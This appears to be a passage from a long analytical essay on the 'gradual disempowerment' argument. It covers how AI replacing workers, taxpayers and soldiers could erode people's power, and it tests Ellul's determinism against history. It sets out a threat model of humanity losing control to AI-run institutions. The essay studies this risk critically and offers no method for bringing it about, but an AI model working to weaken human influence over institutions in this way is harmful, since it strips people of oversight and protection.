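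Governments also need soldiers and police, and recruit them from the population. A ruler who treats that population too badly risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while somebody else overthrows him. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Automated forces would remove this limit on how badly a ruler can treat the population.

These kinds of dependence may not end at the same time. A government could stop needing its citizens' taxes decades before it could replace its army, and some governments already don't need those taxes.

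### The example of oil

Rentier states get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxes on their citizens' work. Their rulers can keep taxes low and pay for the loyalty of the army and the leading families. Citizens who pay little tax have less to withhold from the government, and perhaps less interest in how it spends its money.

Drago and Laine (2025) apply this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that once AI can do people's work, the companies and governments that control it will lose their incentive to invest in people. They think economists who compare AI to the plough or the steam engine are mistaken, because AI will work more like coal or oil. One common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools.

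Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one from oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and its rulers know that the oil may run out. Drago and Laine suggest watching governments' sources of revenue for early signs of the curse. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They also expect a few people to stay in charge, at least for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose control.

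Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had covered too few years and had missed lasting differences between countries that might explain both their oil and their politics. Using data going back to 1800, they found no sign that resource wealth kept dictatorships in power.

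*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. No country produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced even $100 worth per person. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate if "significant" means $500 per person.

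The timing is good evidence for the rentier theory, because oil had no clear effect on politics while foreign companies took the profits and a strong effect once governments took them. But this research is about whether dictatorships become democratic, and people who already live in a democracy have a somewhat different worry. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example, though it still collects most of its revenue from sources other than oil. It therefore shows that a democracy can survive needing its taxpayers somewhat less, which is much easier than surviving without needing them at all.

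Some dictators with plenty of oil still provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had a little over $8,000 per person in yearly resource income between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend oil money on the public when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during one.

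A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still give them hospitals if he fears they will revolt. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear too. If they are right, automating the army would be more dangerous than automating the economy, because the threat of revolt protected people in Oman after the ruler no longer needed their taxes.

### Masters who depend on slaves

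Winner had part of this idea but applied it the other way round. He took it from the philosopher Hegel, who described a master who forces a slave to serve him and thinks this makes him independent, though he now relies on the slave for everything. The slave gains a sense of himself by shaping the material world through his work, which the master never does.

Winner thought people had become the master in this story. They built machines as servants and ended up in what he called "extreme and even pathological dependence" on them. He pointed out that "robot" comes from a Czech word for compulsory labour and reached English through a Karel Čapek play in which artificial workers overthrow humanity, but he thought the real reversal would be much quieter.

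Winner, like Kulveit and colleagues, assumes that the side that needs the other more has less power. Winner used this to explain why people grow weaker as they rely on technical systems, while Kulveit and colleagues use it to explain why people have kept some power over those systems and why they could lose it. People can lose power in both ways at once, for example if a town comes to rely on an automated power company for its heating just as the company stops relying on the town for engineers.

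Winner also used the medical term apraxia, the inability to coordinate one's movements, to describe a whole technical system stopping because one important link has failed. He treated it mainly as a threat that makes people afraid to interfere. But a system this fragile also gives a lot of power to anyone who works at an important link. Winner traced his interest in the subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964, which urged students to put their bodies on the gears and levers until the machine stopped. Critics of technology often recommended this kind of withdrawal, which works best while the system still needs people to operate it.

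Apraxia also suggests that people's power may not decline smoothly. If AI did nine-tenths of a port's work but the rest still needed crane drivers, a strike by a few dozen of them could close the port. They might earn more than any dockers before them until someone automated the cranes.

Mumford came closest to the newer argument. In *The Myth of the Machine* he wrote that the first megamachine could not have run on force alone and needed at least the "passive consent" of the whole community. If people lost faith in the king or resisted, he argued, the machine fell apart. His example was a great revolt that broke up Egypt "soon after" the Great Pyramid, although nearly four centuries separate the two events. Mumford's 1964 remark about automation and disobedient workers contains only half of the newer argument's third step. He saw that people could stop the machine by refusing to cooperate,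 and that automation takes this power away. He did not argue that rulers had treated people better because of this power, and nothing in his account of the Pharaohs suggests that they had. He was also inconsistent about how far the change had gone, writing in 1966 that automated factories still need people and only hide them.

### Slaves, pensioners and shareholders

The Pharaohs are an awkward case for Kulveit and colleagues because they needed an enormous number of workers and got them by conscription and brutal punishment. Mumford noted that the officials who controlled the granaries could control everyone who ate from them. American planters depended completely on enslaved workers, so they paid men with dogs to bring back those who escaped.

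An institution's need for people evidently protects them well only when they can withhold what it needs. The need gives it a reason to keep them alive and working, but also a reason to stop them from leaving. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across much of Europe. English labourers gradually won higher wages and serfdom faded, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe bound their peasants more tightly to the land. Historians still argue about the reasons, but part of the difference was whether a peasant could leave and find a better master.

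Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this, since they claim only that dependence on people limited how badly institutions could treat them. But it makes their argument less general. When those in charge stop needing labor, a worker with a union and a vote has much more to lose than a slave does. A slave might even gain, because an owner with no use for slaves has no reason to chase them, though he also has no reason to feed them.

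Another objection is that plenty of people keep their rights without producing anything. A defender of implicit alignment can say that the state is investing in children, who will work one day, and keeping a promise to pensioners, who once did. That doesn't explain why many countries support adults with severe disabilities who will never hold a job. Sympathy and law clearly explain some of this support. Still, these people live among a majority who earn money, pay taxes and want their relatives looked after. No country has yet faced a situation in which nobody works, so we don't know how it would treat people then.

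Pensioners also vote, and politicians are afraid of them. If votes can protect people who have stopped working, perhaps they could protect everyone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a government would lose less by taking power back from citizens who contributed little. This is true, but having less to lose is not a motive, and officials who have always obeyed election results might go on doing so. This objection is strong where democracy is old and secure, but it offers little to the large part of humanity that cannot now vote a government out.

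People could also live off what they own. A landlord does no work for his rent and often has more influence than his tenants. But if AI systems made the business decisions, shareholders might still end up rich with relatively little influence. Property rights also depend on courts and police to enforce them, and states have confiscated property before. Most people own at most a home and little else, so they would have to acquire a serious stake in AI companies while employers and governments still needed them enough to agree to it.

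### How far replacement has gone

The US labour share, which Kulveit and colleagues described as stable at about 60%, no longer looks stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (reported in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). For nonfarm businesses, the share fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

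Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, so the gap between its figure and 60% does not show a decline. But the fall within the non-farm series is large by itself.

AI probably caused little of the decline in workers' share of income, which began two decades before AI could do much office work. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how businesses record their income. So the new figures undermine the claim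 that the share was stable, but they don't show that AI has started to replace workers on a large scale.

Workers' pay can also rise while their share of output falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital get 40. If output grows to 400 and the workers' share halves to 30%, workers get 120, twice as much as before, but the owners get 280. Workers used to have one and a half times the owners' income and now have less than half of it, which matters if both groups are trying to buy the same land or political influence.

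AI's ability to do paid work has changed much faster than the labour share. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

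The index measures whether an agent can finish a project, so the 41% figure doesn't mean AI has replaced 41% of freelancers. A client may still hire a person out of habit, caution or loyalty. The index leaves out nurses, plumbers and everyone else whose work isn't remote. It also doesn't measure who is responsible if the work goes wrong a year later, or how far agents can run without supervision. Even if agents scored perfectly, governments would still need people as taxpayers and soldiers for as long as people earned most of the income and staffed the army.

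Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would track dependence on people more directly. Statisticians could count AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and record how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. A firm whose AI writes all its reports still depends on people if a human board decides how to act on those reports. It depends on people much less once the AI also chooses the suppliers, sets the budget and decides whether to hire anyone.

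## Which of the critics' predictions did later history refute?

Several of Ellul's boldest claims failed, some of them before he wrote the foreword to *The Technological Bluff* (1988). He was too generous when he wrote there that thirty years of events had confirmed his first book on technique "in its entirety" and that he had nothing to correct. Elwell, who set out to check Ellul's predictions against the past sixty years, is also too generous in thinking that they have held up well.

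Ellul is the main critic to test because Mumford said he was only giving a warning and Winner made few forecasts. *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay in The New Atlantis, notes that Ellul called his forecast a probability that events might prove false, and said it would hold only if people did not assert themselves. The essay also reports an early reviewer's complaint that nobody could falsify the thesis because it was largely true by definition.

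Ellul's proviso that people could assert themselves and change the course of a technology is reasonable, but it doesn't make a failed prediction correct. If people did change that course, they were less powerless than he said. A fair test of each claim needs an outcome that would count against it.

| Claim | What would count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever can be done will be done | Societies that could use a technology decline it for decades | Refuted as a law, true as a tendency |
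| Technique concentrates power in planning states | Centrally planned economies lose to less planned ones | Refuted for states, partly borne out for companies |
| The system cannot correct itself | People cut a harm at its source and it falls | Refuted in general, though greenhouse gases fit it so far |
| People become passive and lives uniform | Mass movements keep changing laws and governments | Passivity refuted, uniformity too vague to test |

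### Whatever can be done will be done

Ellul wrote that people necessarily use every technique as soon as they have it, for good or evil, and he called this "the principal law of our age." He quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

He thought technical progress was irreversible only as a whole, and that people could abandon a single technique if it proved harmful, usually because a newer one had replaced it. One cancelled machine is therefore little evidence against his law. But a law that covers every available technique shouldn't have many exceptions, especially among the most powerful technologies.

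The history of the atomic bomb counts against Ellul's claim that whoever possessed such a weapon would be led to use it. The United States dropped two in August 1945, but nobody has used one in war since, although nine countries now have them. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Ellul also argued that atomic research had to produce a bomb before it could produce a power station, because a power station posed harder problems. This may have been true of the first countries to try, but more than thirty countries have since generated nuclear power, and most of them never built a bomb.

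The United States' refusal to build a supersonic airliner was more ordinary. President Kennedy announced plans for one in June 1963, when Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and aviation officials later forecast a market for 500 planes by 1990. Opponents objected to the cost and the sonic booms. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding the project, leaving two prototypes unfinished. Britain and France went ahead, and their airlines flew fourteen Concordes until 2003, but the United States suffered no obvious harm from staying out. The refusal may not be permanent, since in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flights over land.

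American utilities cancelled nearly half of the roughly 250 nuclear reactors they ordered, mostly because building costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. That was hardly a moral choice. Austrian voters came closer to making one in November 1978, when they voted 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished plant at Zwentendorf. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. But other countries kept building, and the world's reactors generated more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year. Ellul's law clearly fails for Austria, but it fits the world as a whole better, and that is closer to the level at which he meant it.

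President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done this to twin girls. Although his work fits Ellul's law that whatever can be done will be done, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the practice. By contrast, clinics around the world took up in vitro fertilisation within a few years of the first birth in 1978. The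 refusal of germline editing is still recent, however, and in 2025 American start-ups began working towards it.

Ellul himself later wrote, in *The Technological Bluff*, that the economy stops people from doing everything they can, because a country can't afford both every modern machine for every hospital and enough beds. Yet a few pages later he restated his old rule as whatever technique can do "ought to be done". Both statements can be true only if the rule describes a pressure on people rather than a law about what they end up doing, and that weaker claim is much easier to believe.

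### Planning states

Ellul expected the search for efficiency to push economies towards central planning. In farming, for example, he concluded from the agricultural experts of his day that saving the soil and ending famine would take strict planning, backed by officials with the power to move people off the land and decide what those who stayed could grow.

China also imposed collective farming and forced deliveries of grain, which helped cause a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed at least 15 million people, and many estimates are far higher. After 1978 the government let families farm their own plots again and sell part of the crop, and the grain harvest grew by about a third in six years. Higher prices and more fertiliser also helped, but farming improved as planning loosened, the opposite of what Ellul's experts expected.

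A larger test came when communist governments across eastern Europe fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Ellul had seen part of the problem. In *The Technological System*, he reported the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta's view that Soviet socialism failed because it clung to an older industrial model of hierarchy and mass labour. Richta thought modern technology would lead to "decentralization and flexibility" if people let it. Ellul later called Soviet planning the most familiar example of a rational system that had turned irrational, in *The Technological Bluff*.

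He deserves credit for noticing before the collapse that central planning was inefficient, but this undermines his original prediction that the search for efficiency would lead to it.

States did keep growing. French public spending rose from about 35% of GDP in 1960 to about 57% in 2024. But much of this money pays for pensions and health care, and a government can pay pensions without directing what factories make.

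Ellul also expected private firms to grow without any clear limit. In *The Technological System*, he endorsed an engineer's forecast of ever larger machines and companies, and dismissed hopes of smaller ones as "consoling ideologies". But about 70% of American steel now comes from electric furnaces, mostly in mills much smaller than the old steelworks.

His forecast about the police was more accurate. He wrote that they would come to watch everyone, since that is the surest way to catch a criminal in advance, and that the best surveillance would be the kind people hardly notice. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US government was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which few people had noticed. Congress ended that programme in 2015, but only because Snowden had broken the law to reveal it.

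### Ellul and the microcomputer

In 1977 Ellul thought computers were already fast enough for any useful purpose and that their power would level off. He later conceded he was wrong. In 1978 he began a book about computers, but he abandoned it after two hundred pages because the machines were changing faster than he could write.

Computers also gave Ellul hope for a few years. In 1982 he published *Changer de révolution*. Its Brazilian publisher described its theme as the need to rethink revolution in light of recent technical advances and to stop expecting it from working-class politics. Ellul thought the new techniques could help to decentralise society and give people more free time, but only if a libertarian socialism inspired by the anarchists Proudhon and Bakunin came to power at the same time and changed how society paid people and distributed wealth. He thought this opportunity would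 last a few years at most.

By October 1986, when Ellul signed the foreword to *The Technological Bluff*, he thought it was too late, though about four years earlier he had still seen a way out. He insisted, fairly, that his analysis had never changed and that readers had noticed his earlier hope but missed the condition he attached to it.

One of Ellul's reasons was that small computers would end up in networks, which would strengthen the large computers. "The small serves the large," he wrote. Another was the fate of local radio. When France allowed independent stations in the early 1980s, people expected new voices, but the stations depended on money from advertisers, who wanted large audiences. By his account, stations playing rock music and sports news soon outnumbered the cultural ones by about ten to one. He also thought the public had no interest in autonomy, and cited people's use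 of Minitel, the French state's network of home terminals, for games and jokes.

The early web contradicted Ellul, who had judged what people would do with a decentralised network by watching them use the centrally designed Minitel. In April 1993 the physics laboratory CERN gave away the web's software, and anyone with a computer and a phone line could then publish to the world without asking a ministry or a broadcaster. Minitel lost its users to the web and closed in 2012.

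But the web then developed much as his radio stations had. Websites needed advertising too, and advertisers favoured the sites with the most visitors. Google now handles roughly nine in ten web searches, and in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60% of the world market for cloud computing, which is computing power rented over the internet. Small computers such as phones depend on the cloud for much of what they do. Elwell therefore has good reason to argue that digital technology has enlarged and centralised organisations. Ellul was right that computing would concentrate power, but wrong to expect planning states to be its main owners.

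Ellul also blamed computers for unemployment. This looks wrong so far, because French unemployment was lower in 2025 than when he wrote, even though computers had spread to almost every office in the forty years between. But in the same passage he made a point that matters to Kulveit and colleagues: Marx had expected workers to gain power because industry would need more and more of them, and automation reverses this trend. Ellul then turned to the growth of service jobs without asking what would happen to people whom neither factories nor offices needed.

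### Can the system correct itself?

Ellul described the dangers of the insecticide DDT, which had turned up in cows' milk, and then wrote that technique was so weighty that "no obstacle can stop it". In 1972 the United States banned almost all uses of DDT, which had thinned the eggshells of bald eagles. The ban and protection from hunters and developers helped the number of known nesting pairs outside Alaska rise from 417 in 1963 to nearly 9,800 by 2007.

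Air pollution is a larger example. Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, and by 2020 combined American emissions of six common pollutants had fallen by 78%, according to the Environmental Protection Agency, while the economy had more than tripled. Some dirty factories moved abroad, so the law didn't cause the whole drop. But China, where many of them went, also cut the fine particles in its air by about 40% between 2013 and 2021.

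The ozone layer is the hardest case for Ellul, because protecting it required nearly every government to act together. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. An American satellite had measured the same low ozone levels, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, much as Ellul would have expected of a technical system.

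The Montreal Protocol is an example of correction at the source, in Ellul's own sense. Governments agreed in September 1987, a year before *The Technological Bluff* appeared, to cut production of CFCs, and later strengthened the agreement into a ban. Every UN member has since joined. They have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

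Ellul thought that every technical improvement would bring new side effects "no less disastrous" than the old ones. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. Ellul was right that the replacement had a side effect, but it was less dangerous than losing the ozone layer, and governments dealt with it through the same treaty they had used for CFCs.

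The history of greenhouse gas emissions supports his view much better. Governments promised to tackle them at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, Kyoto in 1997 and Paris in 2015, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. Some countries did cut their emissions, and Britain's are about half what they were in 1990, but the world total kept growing for more than thirty years after the problem became widely known.

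A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. But fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so almost everyone who would have to agree to a cut would also have to pay for it. The kind of information that Ellul thought technical processes left out probably explains little of the difference, because governments have measured carbon dioxide carefully since the 1950s.

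### Passive people and uniform lives

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul described an average man who comes home from tiring and incomprehensible work and goes to the cinema to forget that he has never made a decision or started a change in real life. For an hour he imagines himself as the hero who kills the villain.

In December 1955, the year after the book appeared in France, black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began boycotting the city's segregated buses. The boycott lasted 381 days and ended after the courts ruled against segregation. About 20 million Americans joined the first Earth Day in April 1970, eight months before the Clean Air Act became law. By 1981 the Polish trade union Solidarity had nearly 10 million members in a country of about 36 million. Ellul wasn't passive either. He campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism, as The New Atlantis recounts.

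He could have replied, with some evidence, that most people watch while a few march. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 2000 that Americans had withdrawn from clubs, meetings and voting since the 1960s, and suggested that television might explain up to a quarter of the decline. So Americans became less active in ordinary civic life, but not so passive that governments could ignore them.

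Democracy spread for decades after Ellul wrote. About a quarter of the world's countries were democracies in 1974, and more than half were by the early 2000s. Since then the trend has reversed. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates governments, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. It estimated that 72% of people lived in autocracies, the highest share since 1978. That figure depends heavily on India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population and which V-Dem no longer counts as a democracy.

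This decline is serious, but its timing doesn't fit Ellul's account. Democracy made its largest gains in the last quarter of the twentieth century, just as television was reaching most of the world's homes. If screens made people politically helpless, democracy should have weakened in those years.

Whether lives have become more uniform depends on which differences one counts. Linguists think about 40% of the world's 7,000 or so languages are in danger of disappearing, and a teenager in Lagos may carry the same phone as one in Lyon. But until 1965 a husband in France could stop his wife from taking a job, and she had fewer choices about how to live than her granddaughter has. Ellul never said which differences mattered, so these facts can't settle the question.

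### Did countries refuse only what they could do without?

Most of the technologies that were successfully refused offered little economic or military advantage, which could support a weaker version of Ellul's first claim. Concorde never recovered its development costs. Biological weapons added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear ones. Nobody yet knows how to make a country richer by editing embryos. The nine nuclear powers have not used their bombs since 1945, but they have kept them because the threat is valuable. Fossil fuels are the most useful technology on the list, and the world has been least able to give them up.

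*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that societies often fail to invent or use technologies within their reach, because of safety fears, taboos or chance. But one of its examples is that Europeans don't put ice in their drinks, and going without ice doesn't put them at risk of being conquered by a rival.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is closer to the weaker version. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but this did little to slow the spread of its inventions. The paper concludes that regulation could delay the economic effects of AI but probably couldn't hold them back for several decades. It notes that there are few precedents, since hardly any technology has had the potential to raise output tenfold. England is also an imperfect precedent because it used the machines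 itself and was only trying to keep them from other countries. Its failure shows how much those countries wanted the machines, but it doesn't show that a country that disliked them could not have refused them.

Hindsight makes the weaker version look more convincing than it is. People never find out how useful an undeveloped technology would have been, so almost anything they refuse will later seem worthless. It is fairer to ask how valuable they thought it was when they turned it down. In the 1960s many American officials thought the country needed a supersonic airliner to keep its lead in aviation, but Congress cancelled it anyway.

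Nuclear power is the best example of this because its value was already clear. It supplied nearly 30% of Germany's electricity in 2000, when the government agreed with the power companies to phase it out. Germany then burned more coal than it otherwise would have, but remained one of the world's richest countries. Belgium passed a law to do the same in 2003 but repealed it in 2025, after the war in Ukraine made energy expensive and its supply uncertain.

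Germany could bear the disadvantages of refusing nuclear power, and Belgium reversed its refusal when the disadvantages grew, which fits Dafoe's theory better than Ellul's law. A company can drop a product far more easily than a country can give up a source of power. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) found that developers abandon AI systems for many reasons, including ethical concerns. However, their competitors can go on building. Refusal is also easier when someone else's adoption reduces the disadvantages. Austria has done without nuclear power stations since 1978, but it imports some of its electricity from neighbours that have them.

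## Is the gradual disempowerment argument itself determinist?

Ellul's law failed because people refused technologies that he thought they would have to use. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses writers on gradual AI risk of underestimating people in much the same way. He calls both Kulveit and colleagues' argument and Kasirzadeh's account of slow collapse "essentially technologically deterministic". The charge is about half right, because Kulveit and colleagues say too little about how people would fight back but don't treat the outcome as fixed.

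### Jedlička's argument

Jedlička's first premise is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the risk worse and omit negative feedback, which would counteract it. His second is that they treat society as a set of interacting systems, an approach that sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act. His third is that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. He concludes that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, and that anyone who predicts one repeats the determinism that historians of technology rejected.

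Jedlička's first premise is wrong as he states it. Kulveit and colleagues start from negative feedback, such as strikes and elections, and worry that AI will weaken it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, by another critic, makes almost the opposite complaint, that their framework depends on society being healthy enough for corrective feedback to work. A fairer version of Jedlička's complaint is that Kulveit and colleagues consider how AI could weaken people's efforts to correct institutions, but not how much harder people might try as things got worse.

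This omission matters a lot. In the earlier model, an institution drifts one unit a year from what people want, and people correct a fixed share of the accumulated error. Suppose instead that they get angrier as the error E grows, so that the share they correct is c × E. The error then stops growing when c × E² = 1, which happens at

E = 1/√c

Both versions below start with an error of 2, and then AI makes people's efforts four times weaker.

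| | Fixed share | Share that rises with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 2 |
| After AI | 8 | 4 |
| After AI, with three linked institutions | No limit | 5.9 |

If people respond more strongly as things get worse, AI can weaken them considerably without the error growing forever. But they have to notice the error first. Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and apparent prosperity to mask the early loss of influence, in which case people might not respond strongly until they had little power left.

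The history of resistance also gives Jedlička's argument less support than it needs. His main examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who smashed threshing machines from 1830. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and the textile machines stayed. The Swing rioters had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites, judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. So people often resist, but they don't usually win, and a forecaster needs to know whether they will.

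### What he would add

Jedlička wants forecasters to include several social mechanisms, his term for recurring processes through which people and institutions affect what a technology does. One is interpretation. People act on what they believe, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, politicians will face demands to restrict AI.

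Shared beliefs can then turn into movements and countermovements. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, in conflict with people who have lost their work or their independence to it. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Hollywood's writers, an early example, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But they had leverage because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage.

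Economists call it lock-in when early choices become hard to reverse. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty in the United States. Jedlička thinks that decisions about AI, such as whether developers publish their models for anyone to run, could have similarly lasting effects. He also expects countries to diverge. Europe's welfare states may cope with job losses better than the United States, and China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it.

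His last two mechanisms, attachment and reactance, are psychological. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort while separated from their mothers. Other people may feel reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away, so one patient might feel confined by a robot carer that another loves.

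These mechanisms are all plausible, but several could make disempowerment worse. People who love their AI companions will be slow to campaign against them, and a government that hands its benefits system to AI may find that decision as hard to reverse as a choice of railway gauge. The list therefore shows that more futures are possible than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that disempowerment is unlikely. Jedlička concedes that he has not worked out the conditions under which each mechanism would decide the outcome.

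He builds on them to propose what he calls a social singularity. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical threshold, such as an explosion in machine intelligence, beyond which society changes profoundly. A social singularity is a break in society caused by people expecting that threshold, and it can happen before the threshold is reached or even if the threshold is never reached. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect AI itself, so ordinary protests and slow regulation don't count. For example, warnings of mass unemployment might frighten voters into banning the systems that would have caused it. The expectation could also speed AI up, if governments raced to reach the threshold first.

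This is the most valuable idea in the paper, because people have the most power to resist while institutions still need them. A general strike might achieve nothing in an automated economy, but workers who see that economy coming can strike now. But Jedlička gives no way to tell whether a social singularity is approaching. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolution broke out, so thirty years without one would not be evidence against his view. He also allows that a failed revolt could entrench whoever was in power.

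### Would those who resist lose?

Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist, but think they will lose out to those who don't. They also propose countermeasures, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. People could have AI delegates that argue for their interests faster than any human could. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether, but they write that it is currently possible to intervene. This is a soft determinism, in which the pressure runs strongly in one direction but people could still overcome it if enough of them acted together.

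The claim that resisters lose depends on competition staying severe. If the great powers agreed on common limits, or if AI gave its users only a modest advantage, many resisters could hold out indefinitely.

Some of the pressure to adopt AI would remain without competition. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if a ruler can control them, don't take bribes or build up power of their own, so a dictator with no foreign enemies might still want them. Lonely people may choose AI companions for their patience, whatever others do. But people would then be adopting AI because it tempted them rather than because competition forced them to, and societies have some experience regulating temptations.

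Jedlička cites Dafoe's 2015 article for its definition of determinism but does not answer its theory of competition. Instead, he repeats the historian Alex Roland's version of the open door metaphor, which Dafoe had already answered.

### "Already written" or "normal"?

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, takes a truly determinist view of AI. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

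Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible. Two men independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two inventors of the telephone went to the patent office on the same day in 1876. Separate civilisations also converge. In 1519 the Spanish found that the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years apart from the Old World, had irrigation, currency, tax officials and street grids. Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Countries kept nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning has no substitute either, but it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation's restraint proves little. They conclude that AI able to replace workers entirely is coming, and that the only choice is whether to hasten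 it or wait for someone else to build it.

The evidence for determinism is much better for invention than for adoption. The telephone would have been invented without Alexander Graham Bell. But similarities between societies that took 10,000 years to develop can't show whether one society could resist a technology for fifty years. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but they treat this as a detail, even though a thirty-year delay would last most of a person's working life.

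In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, replied that their theory is unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology nobody developed was not decisive. He noted that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. His better example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. This shows that people can steer technology by making a preferable version competitive. It's less clear that they could do this with AI. A household gets the same electricity from a solar farm as from a coal plant, but an employer who uses AI to assist a worker still has to pay the worker, a cost that full automation would remove.

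Barnett and colleagues also welcome the result. In *Life after work*, published two weeks later, they accept that wages may fall below what a person needs to survive, but expect most people to be far better off because of other income, such as investment returns. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning about this from Beren Millidge, who observed that England's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

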